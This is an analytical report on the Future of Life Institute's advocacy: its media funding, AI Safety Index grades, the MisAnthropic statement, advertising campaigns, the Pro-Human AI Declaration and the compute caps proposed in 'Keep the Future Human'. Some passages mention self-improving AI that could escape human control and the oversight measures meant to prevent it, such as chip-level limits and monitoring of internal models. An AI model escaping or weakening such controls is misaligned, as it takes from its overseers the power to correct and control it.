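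Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage and that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. People at several host newsrooms also told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* was more critical, accusing the donors of paying to place reporters who would amplify their concerns.

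OpenAI did not show that the story was wrong, and Tani found that some fellows had written favorably about AI or criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Still, by paying for more reporters on the subject it cares about, a funder can influence coverage without asking for a particular story. NBC also should have told readers about FLI's money when it first published the story, without OpenAI having to complain.

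The accelerator gives FLI more direct influence, because FLI chooses the projects and announces which topics it prefers. This matters more for some of the projects FLI has said it might fund, such as a daily AI news account on TikTok or a newsletter explaining new safety research. People may rely on these as they would on journalism, even though the money comes from an organization that campaigns on the same subject. The influence matters little when an entertainer accepts a sponsor for one video, since viewers are used to that.

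FLI requires every creator it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", according to its *Digital Media Accelerator* page. Some of its opponents seem to have lower standards for disclosure. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a campaign that paid influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. Some of their posts were labelled as advertising but did not always make clear who had paid.

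Under FLI's rule, viewers who notice the disclosure at least learn where the money came from. But the rule does not specify how prominent the disclosure must be, so a line at the bottom of a video description might satisfy it. Creators also do not have to disclose whether FLI suggested the topic or saw a draft, which viewers would need to know to judge how independent the video was.

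## Grading AI companies

Since late 2024 FLI has asked outside experts to grade the safety practices of leading AI developers. By July 2026 it had published four editions of the results, called the AI Safety Index, and no company had scored above a C+. The grades give journalists and politicians a simple ranking, and FLI hopes they will put "reputational pressure" on companies that might otherwise favor profit over safety.

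### How the grading works

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies. FLI mainly selected developers of the most capable models, which it identified from a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This edition added the French company Mistral. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced research.

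FLI staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The table gives some of the topics, with the grades of the two highest-ranked companies.

| Domain | Indicators | Some of the topics | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, military use | B- | C |
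| Safety frameworks | 4 | Danger thresholds, who can stop a release | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B | C |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reports, positions on AI laws | B+ | B- |

Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as company policies, technical reports, benchmark results and news stories. FLI cannot check what companies say about themselves, so it assumes their official reports are truthful. It also sent each company 35 questions about matters that are often secret, including how the company uses its own models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

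Seven volunteers graded the companies: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. FLI gave them a scale based on absolute standards but let them decide how much weight to give each indicator.

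FLI averages the reviewers' marks in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. On its scale, a B- starts at 2.7 points, a C+ at 2.3 and a C at 2.0. Anthropic's six letter grades would average 2.55 if each domain had scored the minimum for its grade. Some domains scored above the minimum, so its actual overall score was 2.66, which is 0.04 points short of a B-.

OpenAI scored 2.28, 0.02 points below a C+. FLI's table therefore gives it a C, but the text of the same report calls it a C+.

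### The grades so far

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

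The order of the top three has been fairly stable, but small changes in grades mean little because the indicators and reviewers also change. The winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators and eight reviewers, according to a news story copied on Longterm Wiki. FLI then added two indicators on current harms, covering major safety incidents and military use. The panel shrank to seven even though Trager joined, so two earlier reviewers must have left. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of those companies may have become less careful, but a stricter panel would have produced the same pattern.

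### Existential safety

Existential safety is the domain closest to FLI's main concern, and companies do worst in it. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that all eight companies received Ds and Fs in winter 2025. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

The four indicators in this domain are a company's published strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". Those companies scored higher than the rest because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers, so a company can get a D+ here without an explicit strategy.

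These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' own views about AI. One reviewer rejected interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Many researchers at AI companies would dispute that, since finding a dangerous tendency is often the first step toward removing it. A reviewer who believes nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence would find it hard to give any company a good grade for planning to build it.

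The overall grade can hide a low grade in existential safety because all six domains count equally. A company with an F in existential safety and As in the other five domains would still get a B+.

### What one grade rests on

Anthropic's B- for its safety framework draws on both documents and reviewers' opinions. The main document is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. The reviewers considered it the most detailed of the nine frameworks. It defines levels of risk, describes how people might misuse a model, makes one officer responsible for the policy, and provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Anyone can check these features by reading the policy.

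In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, its decision on whether to pause would depend partly on what its competitors were doing. The reviewers also complained that companies rarely express their danger thresholds in numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards.

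Reviewers can disagree about how much the lost promise should count. One thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Someone who agreed might give the framework a D, reasoning that a detailed policy is worth little if the company can set it aside under competitive pressure. Another could accept the same facts and give an A-, because most rivals publish far less. Those two grades would average 2.35 points, a C+, and readers would not learn that the reviewers had disagreed.

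FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. Its summary does include some differences between them. For example, when companies had published almost nothing about whistleblowing, some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported either. FLI could publish the highest and lowest mark for each grade without naming the reviewers.

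### What companies have said and done

Mistral said the index penalizes companies that release open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe.

The complaint has some merit. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But openness does not explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework, and it did not stop the company from answering FLI's questions.

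Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered, compared with little interest at first. Participation has risen since summer 2025, when only three of seven companies (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) had responded, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). However, answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can improve its grade by taking part without changing anything else.

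Tegmark did not name any safety practice that a company had changed because of the index. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks before the 2026 edition, but FLI linked this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause, which the index made easier to see but evidently did not prevent.

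### The examiner is also a campaigner

FLI grades these companies while also seeking laws that would stop them from building superintelligence. Axios objected to this dual role when the 2026 edition appeared, and added that several of the reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. A company that receives a bad grade can reasonably ask whether any safety program would have satisfied FLI.

As a safeguard, FLI has the panel assign all the grades. FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". This presumably means conflicts involving the companies, because some of the reviewers have close ties to FLI. Russell appeared in FLI's first film about autonomous weapons and advised on the pause letter, and FLI has funded the Berkeley center he directs. Revanur's organization has also received FLI money and joined FLI's campaign against deepfakes. These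 ties do not show that either reviewer graded unfairly, but a panel chosen by someone else would be more convincing.

FLI also limits the panel's work by choosing the companies and indicators, collecting the evidence and writing up the results. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern FLI's own activities: whether a company answered FLI's survey, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

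If the reviewers gave every indicator in that domain equal weight, the statement would count for one-sixtieth of the overall grade. Going from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 points, more than Anthropic needed for a B-. This is only an illustration, since the reviewers may weigh indicators differently. Even so, a company's refusal to support FLI's policy is weak evidence that it shares too little information, and FLI would lose very little by dropping the indicator.

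FLI also has a possible conflict of interest in Anthropic's favor. It refuses money from AI companies, but Tallinn, one of its directors, was an early investor in Anthropic (LessWrong, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*). Anthropic has come first in every edition. Nothing suggests that Tallinn influenced the grades, and Anthropic publishes more about safety than most of its rivals.

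The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. A panel unusually worried about AI may mark every company down, but this alone would not put Anthropic ahead of xAI. They differ largely on things readers can check, such as which company has published a whistleblower policy. Whether the best company deserves a C+ or a B+ is much harder to settle. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the results are averaged expert assessments, not an audit.

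### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, four months after FLI ranked Anthropic first, three of FLI's leaders signed a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after an initial public offering that raised more than $81 billion.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long, accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, even as it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

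The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) led the effort, according to its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, and the statement's website lists CAIS contact addresses. Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, signed as individuals with their FLI titles, but FLI itself did not sign. FLI has funded research through CAIS, but there is no evidence that it paid for the statement or helped to write it. Tegmark promoted the statement and urged people to think twice before they invested and risked "the lives of their loved ones", The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported.

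At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and the total later passed 1,000. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, signed alongside leaders of the protest group PauseAI. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) emphasized how rarely these people agree. Some signatories run other technology companies and may have commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic, but that does not apply to most of the academics.

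Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, as the index had already reported. Its investor filing also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The lobbying claim is harder to assess. CAIS alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, but a company can ask for changes to a bill because it thinks they would improve it. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) noted that the statement concerns the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

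Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but it had answered similar criticism in October. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had listed costly decisions the company had made for safety. They included its support for California's SB 53, the delayed release of its powerful Mythos model, and its dispute with the Department of War. Anthropic had also drafted a federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that any such override should be narrow and come with a very strong national standard.

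Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but they do not refute the charge that it is speeding up the technology it warns about. Anthropic has argued that "you can't do safety from second place". If other companies would build self-improving AI anyway, having a more careful company in the lead might make the technology safer. But its lead also gives competitors a reason to hurry, and any of them could make the same argument.

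FLI can consistently call Anthropic unsafe and rank it first, because the best company in a weak group can still be unsafe. But signing the statement made FLI's position as an examiner more awkward. Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, also signed it. FLI publishes the index twice a year, so he could help grade Anthropic again after publicly declaring it unsafe, unless FLI changes the panel or recuses him.

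## Mass advertising and cross-party coalitions

FLI's pause letter, policy papers and safety index were mostly for people who already followed AI, such as researchers, officials and journalists. In February 2026 it began buying television time to reach people who did not. It also brought together labor unions, churches, conservative broadcasters and progressive groups behind a common declaration.

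Aguirre explained the reasoning in two interviews. He told Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, that AI companies had too much money to make to regulate themselves, and that only the government could still correct their course. But Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article for The Verge, that Aguirre also thought the Trump administration was backing the companies and wanted to keep them unrestrained. Expert advice can help officials who want to write a good law, but it rarely sways those who oppose any law. If enough voters care about the issue, they might sway those officials.

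### The "Protect What's Human" advertisements

The campaign began on 9 February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI's announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), put the budget at up to $8 million, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million.

The $8 million total is more than FLI spent on all its media and outreach in 2025, and comes to about 26 cents for each of the five states' roughly 30 million residents. The rival AI super PACs spent more than two and a half times that total on one New York primary.

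The two 60-second spots, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, and parents talking to their children. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates "that shaped us". In the other, the narrator says that tools have always made people faster and stronger but never replaced the people who held them. That spot closes with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI", Combs reported.

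The spots are about work and relationships and leave out extinction and superintelligence, FLI's main concerns. One likely reason is the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public worries least about existential risk. The slogan does not mention a bill, so the campaign is unlikely to use much of FLI's small lobbying allowance.

Aguirre used more alarming language when he spoke to Cardinal & Pine, saying that AI posed risks "to the human race as a whole" and that people had "a matter of a year or two" to get it under control. He described outside safety testing before release, similar to that for new drugs, as a "bare minimum".

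The advertisements are not dishonest, since FLI also campaigns on jobs and on chatbots that harm children. But a viewer can agree that machines should not raise children without supporting a ban on superintelligence, or even having heard of one.

FLI said it chose these states partly because people there were already feeling AI's economic impact, according to an AFP report in Dawn, but that was true of much of the country. In the launch announcement, it also said that several of the five were considering AI laws and that large majorities in all of them supported regulation.

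Another likely explanation is that all five states were due to elect a US senator in November 2026, and in four of them the incumbent was retiring. FLI did not give this as a reason, and as a charity it could not favor a candidate, but it complained in the announcement that ordinary Americans' views were missing from "the 2026 election conversation". If enough voters in an open race ask about AI, candidates from both parties have to take a position.

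### The New Orleans meeting

FLI built its coalition at a conference in a New Orleans hotel. *Keep The Future Human* (2026), FLI's website for the meeting, gives the dates as 26–28 January, although Nguyen put it early in the month. About 90 political, religious and community leaders came, and none knew who else was on the list until they walked into the room. Those who spoke to Nguyen said Tegmark had invited them. One of them, Joe Allen of the advocacy group Humans First, had also attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

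Keeping the guest list secret beforehand probably helped, because a union official might have stayed home after seeing the names of Steve Bannon's associates, as might a conservative after seeing those of the people who persuaded Bernie Sanders to run for president. The participants also met under the Chatham House Rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This meant they could agree with an opponent without having to defend it publicly.

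FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's work on the future, called this "a very deliberate design choice". At other conferences, she had seen companies dominate the discussion because of their size and money. The decision reversed the approach of the 2017 Asilomar meeting, whose 23 principles had the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

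Although the participants disagree about almost everything else, they approved every position in the final text with at least 94% support. FLI had chosen guests who were already fed up with technology companies and had left out the people most likely to object. The vote therefore shows agreement only among the industry's critics on the left and right, rather than between the left and right in general.

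Besides hosting, FLI wrote the preamble and ran the workshops that produced the draft. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting after months of conversations with Tegmark.

### The declaration

FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. The announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), describes 33 principles under five themes. The published text also has 33, although AFP reported 34.

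| Theme | Principles | Some of the demands |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | A conditional ban on superintelligence; off-switches; no AI that improves or copies itself on its own |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts; democratic support for major changes to work and society |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Testing of chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content; no exploiting of children's attachment |
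| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete personal data, including from training sets |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; no undue company influence over rules |

The ban on superintelligence would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. FLI had made the same demand in a separate statement in October 2025. Companies would have to test whether a chatbot increased suicidal thoughts or made mental illness worse before releasing it. Executives would face criminal penalties only if they were responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for systems that caused catastrophic harm.

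The principles vary greatly in precision. A legislator could turn the labeling principle into a bill fairly easily, but a court would find almost nothing to apply in the principle that AI development should prioritize "solving real problems".

### Who signed, and what they agreed to

More than 40 organizations backed the declaration at its launch, according to Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA*. By 23 November, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) showed 908 individuals and 313 organizations as backers. They included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right, and Ralph Nader and the Progressive Democrats of America on the left. Other backers included the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and AI researchers such as Bengio and Russell.

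The number of organizations is a poor guide to their strength. The list FLI published with its poll results mixes national unions with tiny businesses and personal projects, and some names appear twice. It also includes FLI itself and groups that FLI has funded. The teachers' union or the evangelicals' leader can reach far more voters than most of the other names combined.

The January text of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) asked signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest US union federation, signed with a statement of eight demands of its own, including stronger collective bargaining. Nguyen's article first listed the whole federation as a signatory, based on information from FLI that FLI later corrected. Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that the provisions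 on liability and competition still needed work.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also signed, although in 2025 he had set up a team there to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. He may sincerely believe that nobody should build one until it is controllable. But if the head of a superintelligence project and people who want to end all such projects can sign the same text, it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is who decides when the technology is safe enough.

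FLI's allies then presented the declaration to very different audiences. Ekō, an international online campaign group, runs a public petition for it. On the petition page, also called *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō attacks "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and warns that AI will make the rich richer. Ekō says the organizers asked for help making this the largest public campaign on AI in history. A figure of one million signatures was circulating by September, but the petition page shows no total to confirm it.

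Humans First took a similar message to conservatives. It held nine town halls in less than a month, beginning in Florida, and Allen promoted the tour on Bannon's program, according to Spitfire News. Dividing the work this way is sensible, since each group knows its own audience. As a result, though, people who sign a petition and people who attend a town hall may have quite different ideas of what they support.

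### What the polls measured

FLI released the declaration with a Tavern Research poll of 1,004 likely voters, conducted online on 19 and 20 February. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, so after weighting, the poll is only as precise as a random sample of about 435 people. That is precise enough for most of the results because the majorities were large.

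| Question | Chose or agreed with FLI's position | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and strong oversight, or fast and lightly regulated AI | 80% | 10% |
| Protect relationships and children, or allow AI tutors and companions | 73% | 15% |
| Companies responsible for harm, or only for real negligence and fraud | 72% | 15% |
| Prevent monopolies and share benefits, or accept concentration | 69% | 16% |
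| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 69% | 9% |

On the first question, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose FLI's side.

The wording of the questions made FLI's position easy to choose. In the first question, FLI's option combined human control, protection for children, privacy, accountability and limits on concentrated power, so a voter could pick it for any one of these. The alternative offered speed, few rules and a larger role for markets, but did not mention faster medical progress or keeping ahead of China, which is the argument politicians use against regulation. In the second question, neither option exactly matched the view of a parent who wanted AI tutors with strict safeguards.

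The superintelligence question had a different weakness. Respondents rated their agreement with a single statement, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements on subjects they have not thought about. More than a fifth of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

An independent poll also supports FLI's claim that the public is worried. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk about* cites the network's own survey from May, in which 65% of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs and 67% thought the federal government probably or certainly would not make sure that people used AI appropriately. The poll does not show support for a ban, and people who doubt that the government can handle AI may not want to give it much more power.

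If large majorities already favor regulation, as the polls suggest, FLI doesn't need its advertisements to change many minds, but it does need them to make people care enough to call a legislator or change their vote. FLI's published results show what voters prefer, but not how much AI matters to them compared with prices or health care when they choose a candidate.

It is unclear whether the advertisements had that effect. FLI set no measurable target when it launched them, and its poll came only ten days later. The poll was also national, and the five states have about 9% of the country's population. It therefore probably included only about 90 people who could have seen the advertisements on local television, far too few to detect a modest change. A better test would have asked voters in the five states and in similar states the same questions before and after the campaign, and counted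 their contacts with legislators.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September FLI held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which it says more than 650 people attended. Sanders and Bannon took part. According to The National's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to join AI event in Washington* (2026), the program also included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the teachers' union, the Archbishop of San Francisco and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, was also due to appear.

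The assembly was well timed. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive and Musk had agreed. Trump spent the day before the assembly posting that fears about AI were a "HOAX". *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. So much else happened that week that nobody can say how much the assembly contributed to her decision.

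The speakers agreed more on the problem than on the remedy. Greg Casar, a progressive congressman from Texas, wanted to ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control", The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reported. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, spoke about the dignity of work and suspected that AI executives calling for rules wanted a monopoly. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would have independent evaluators assess the most advanced models.

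Trahan's bill has sponsors from both parties and fits the declaration's principle on independent oversight. But the bill concerns evaluating models rather than banning them, so supporting it would not commit anyone to FLI's main demand.

### Turning breadth into law

Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". That is true of the declaration's general aims but less true of legislation, where the AFL-CIO wants stronger bargaining rights that many free-market Republicans would oppose. Roy told the assembly that some of his Republican friends had already scolded him for raising questions about AI.

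Weingarten defended the approach, telling Nguyen that her union could press legislators on child safety by itself, but that they would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and people from the opposing party joined in. She said a statement of principles was only a start.

Her argument is strongest when the coalition wants to stop something. Opponents of federal preemption did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. Passing a law is harder, because someone has to write definitions, choose an enforcer and decide who pays. The declaration postpones those choices, and each one can drive away a partner.

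It also has powerful opponents. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies, not Congress, should police safety, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Johnson helps decide which bills reach a vote, so even a broad coalition may fail if it cannot persuade a few members of Congress.

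### General hostility to AI

FLI says its campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human", and the declaration expresses hope for AI tools that improve health and prosperity. Even Buterin, who objected to FLI's turn to mass politics, praised the declaration. But an advertisement about machines replacing teachers and friends does not help viewers distinguish a dangerous system from a useful one. Ekō's petition presents the declaration as a better path for people who call themselves simply "anti-AI", while also blaming AI for spying, propaganda and higher energy bills.

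Public anger may also produce laws that have little to do with FLI's concerns. Roy's constituents complained to him about data centers' water use and noise. In the week of the assembly, House leaders planned a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers. Voters may well need that protection, but the bill would not test models or stop companies from building superintelligence. It would also let members of Congress tell worried voters that they had acted on AI.

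Another danger is that the issue becomes partisan after all. In February, FLI found that most Trump voters wanted strong oversight of AI, but seven months later Trump started calling fears about AI a hoax. Trahan told reporters that his position made things harder for her Republican colleagues. Bannon and Beck can reach Trump's supporters in a way FLI cannot, but they would now have to persuade those supporters that the president is wrong.

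## How the demands moved from principles to prohibition

In 2017, FLI asked AI developers for little more than care and cooperation, and some of the companies' leaders signed its principles. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 calls for a ban on superintelligence and criminal penalties for some executives. The table compares FLI's five main texts on advanced AI. One of them, "Keep the Future Human", is an essay by Aguirre rather than a joint statement, but FLI ran a contest to spread its ideas.

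| Text | Whom it addresses | What it restricts | For how long | Who enforces | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Researchers, developers and funders | Nothing outright; "strict" controls on self-improving AI | No end date | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Pause letter, 2023 | AI laboratories, then governments | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Not stated, but laboratories were to write safety rules during the pause |
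| "Keep the Future Human", 2025 | Governments, above all those of the US and China | AI that exceeds set amounts of computation; AGI without safety guarantees | Indefinitely, with adjustable limits | Regulators, courts and controls built into chips | Much better scientific understanding and a worldwide discussion |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Nobody in particular | Developing superintelligence | Until both conditions are met | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
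| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Mainly companies and lawmakers | Superintelligence, AI that improves itself on its own, untested chatbots and more | No end date, except for the ban on superintelligence | Not stated for the ban | The same two conditions, for superintelligence only |

The change is clearest in the clauses on AI that improves itself. In 2017 FLI called for "strict safety and control measures" for such AI. In 2025 Aguirre thought it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and the 2026 declaration ruled them out.

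The demands did not get steadily stricter, though. The October 2025 statement calls for narrower restrictions than the essay Aguirre published seven months earlier, which also calls for restrictions on AGI.

### The Asilomar Principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. The fifth reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The last, which begins "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", allows for the possibility that people may build superintelligence and addresses who should benefit from it.

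More than 800 people supported the principles early on, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, according to GeekWire. The total later reached 5,720. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, also names Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook.

The principles could attract such people because they required little of them. The head of a laboratory could promise to cooperate on safety without delaying a product, and nobody would check whether the promise was kept. Legislators could endorse the principles just as easily, as California's did in 2018. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) repeated them in the year of the pause letter. FLI has not disowned the principles. In December 2026, its website's description for search engines still said that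 the Future of Life Institute was "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles".

### "Keep the Future Human"

On 5 March 2025 Aguirre, then the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, published the most detailed plan anyone at FLI has produced for preventing superintelligence. He proposes limiting the computation that goes into AI, which is much easier to measure than intelligence.

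One of the plan's two caps would limit a developer to 10^27 operations in total to produce a model and its outputs. That is a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Aguirre believed it was more than any existing system had used. By the rule of thumb for training, a model with 2 trillion parameters could process about 83 trillion tokens before reaching the cap.

The other cap, of 10^20 operations per second, limits how fast a finished system can run. If a system thinks much faster than people, it could do a great deal before anyone noticed. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model, so his cap would allow roughly 100,000 chips. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 per second.

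Governments would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves. A chip could stop working after a licensed amount of computation until it received new permission, or connect only to chips in an approved group. It could also help prove its location. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip's signed reply reaches a monitoring station within two milliseconds of the request, the chip must be within 300 kilometers. Aguirre thinks this is practical because so few companies make advanced chips, and only one company makes the machines that etch them.

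The caps are meant to stop superintelligence, but Aguirre doubts that they are low enough to prevent a dangerous AGI. He relies on liability and licensing to do that. He defines AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing those tasks well), and considers the combination much more dangerous than any one or two of these properties.

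A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A very capable system that only answers questions is general and intelligent but does not act by itself, and a simple personal assistant may be general and autonomous without being very capable. The developers of all three could avoid the strictest liability. If a system were highly autonomous, general and intelligent, everyone responsible for it would be strictly liable for any harm, and some executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by showing that the system was safe and controllable.

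Aguirre hopes these penalties would lead companies to give up on AGI until they could control it. In the meantime, a regulator would set up a licensing system requiring developers of the most capable models to have numerical safety guarantees before they started work.

Aguirre acknowledges some of the weaknesses. One study found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^27 operations in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2030, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same protection. Faster chips would also bring smaller and smaller groups of machines under the rules. The Future of Life Institute's site for the essay calls the measures "all politically feasible", but in the essay Aguirre says political will is the main thing missing.

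### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released its next major text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Government published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a single sentence, the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The sentence doesn't specify a computing limit, regulator or deadline.

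The statement's supporters disagree about what to call its demand. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, emphasized "for now". Both are right that the prohibition is conditional, but nobody can meet either condition today, so a law based on the statement would begin as a ban.

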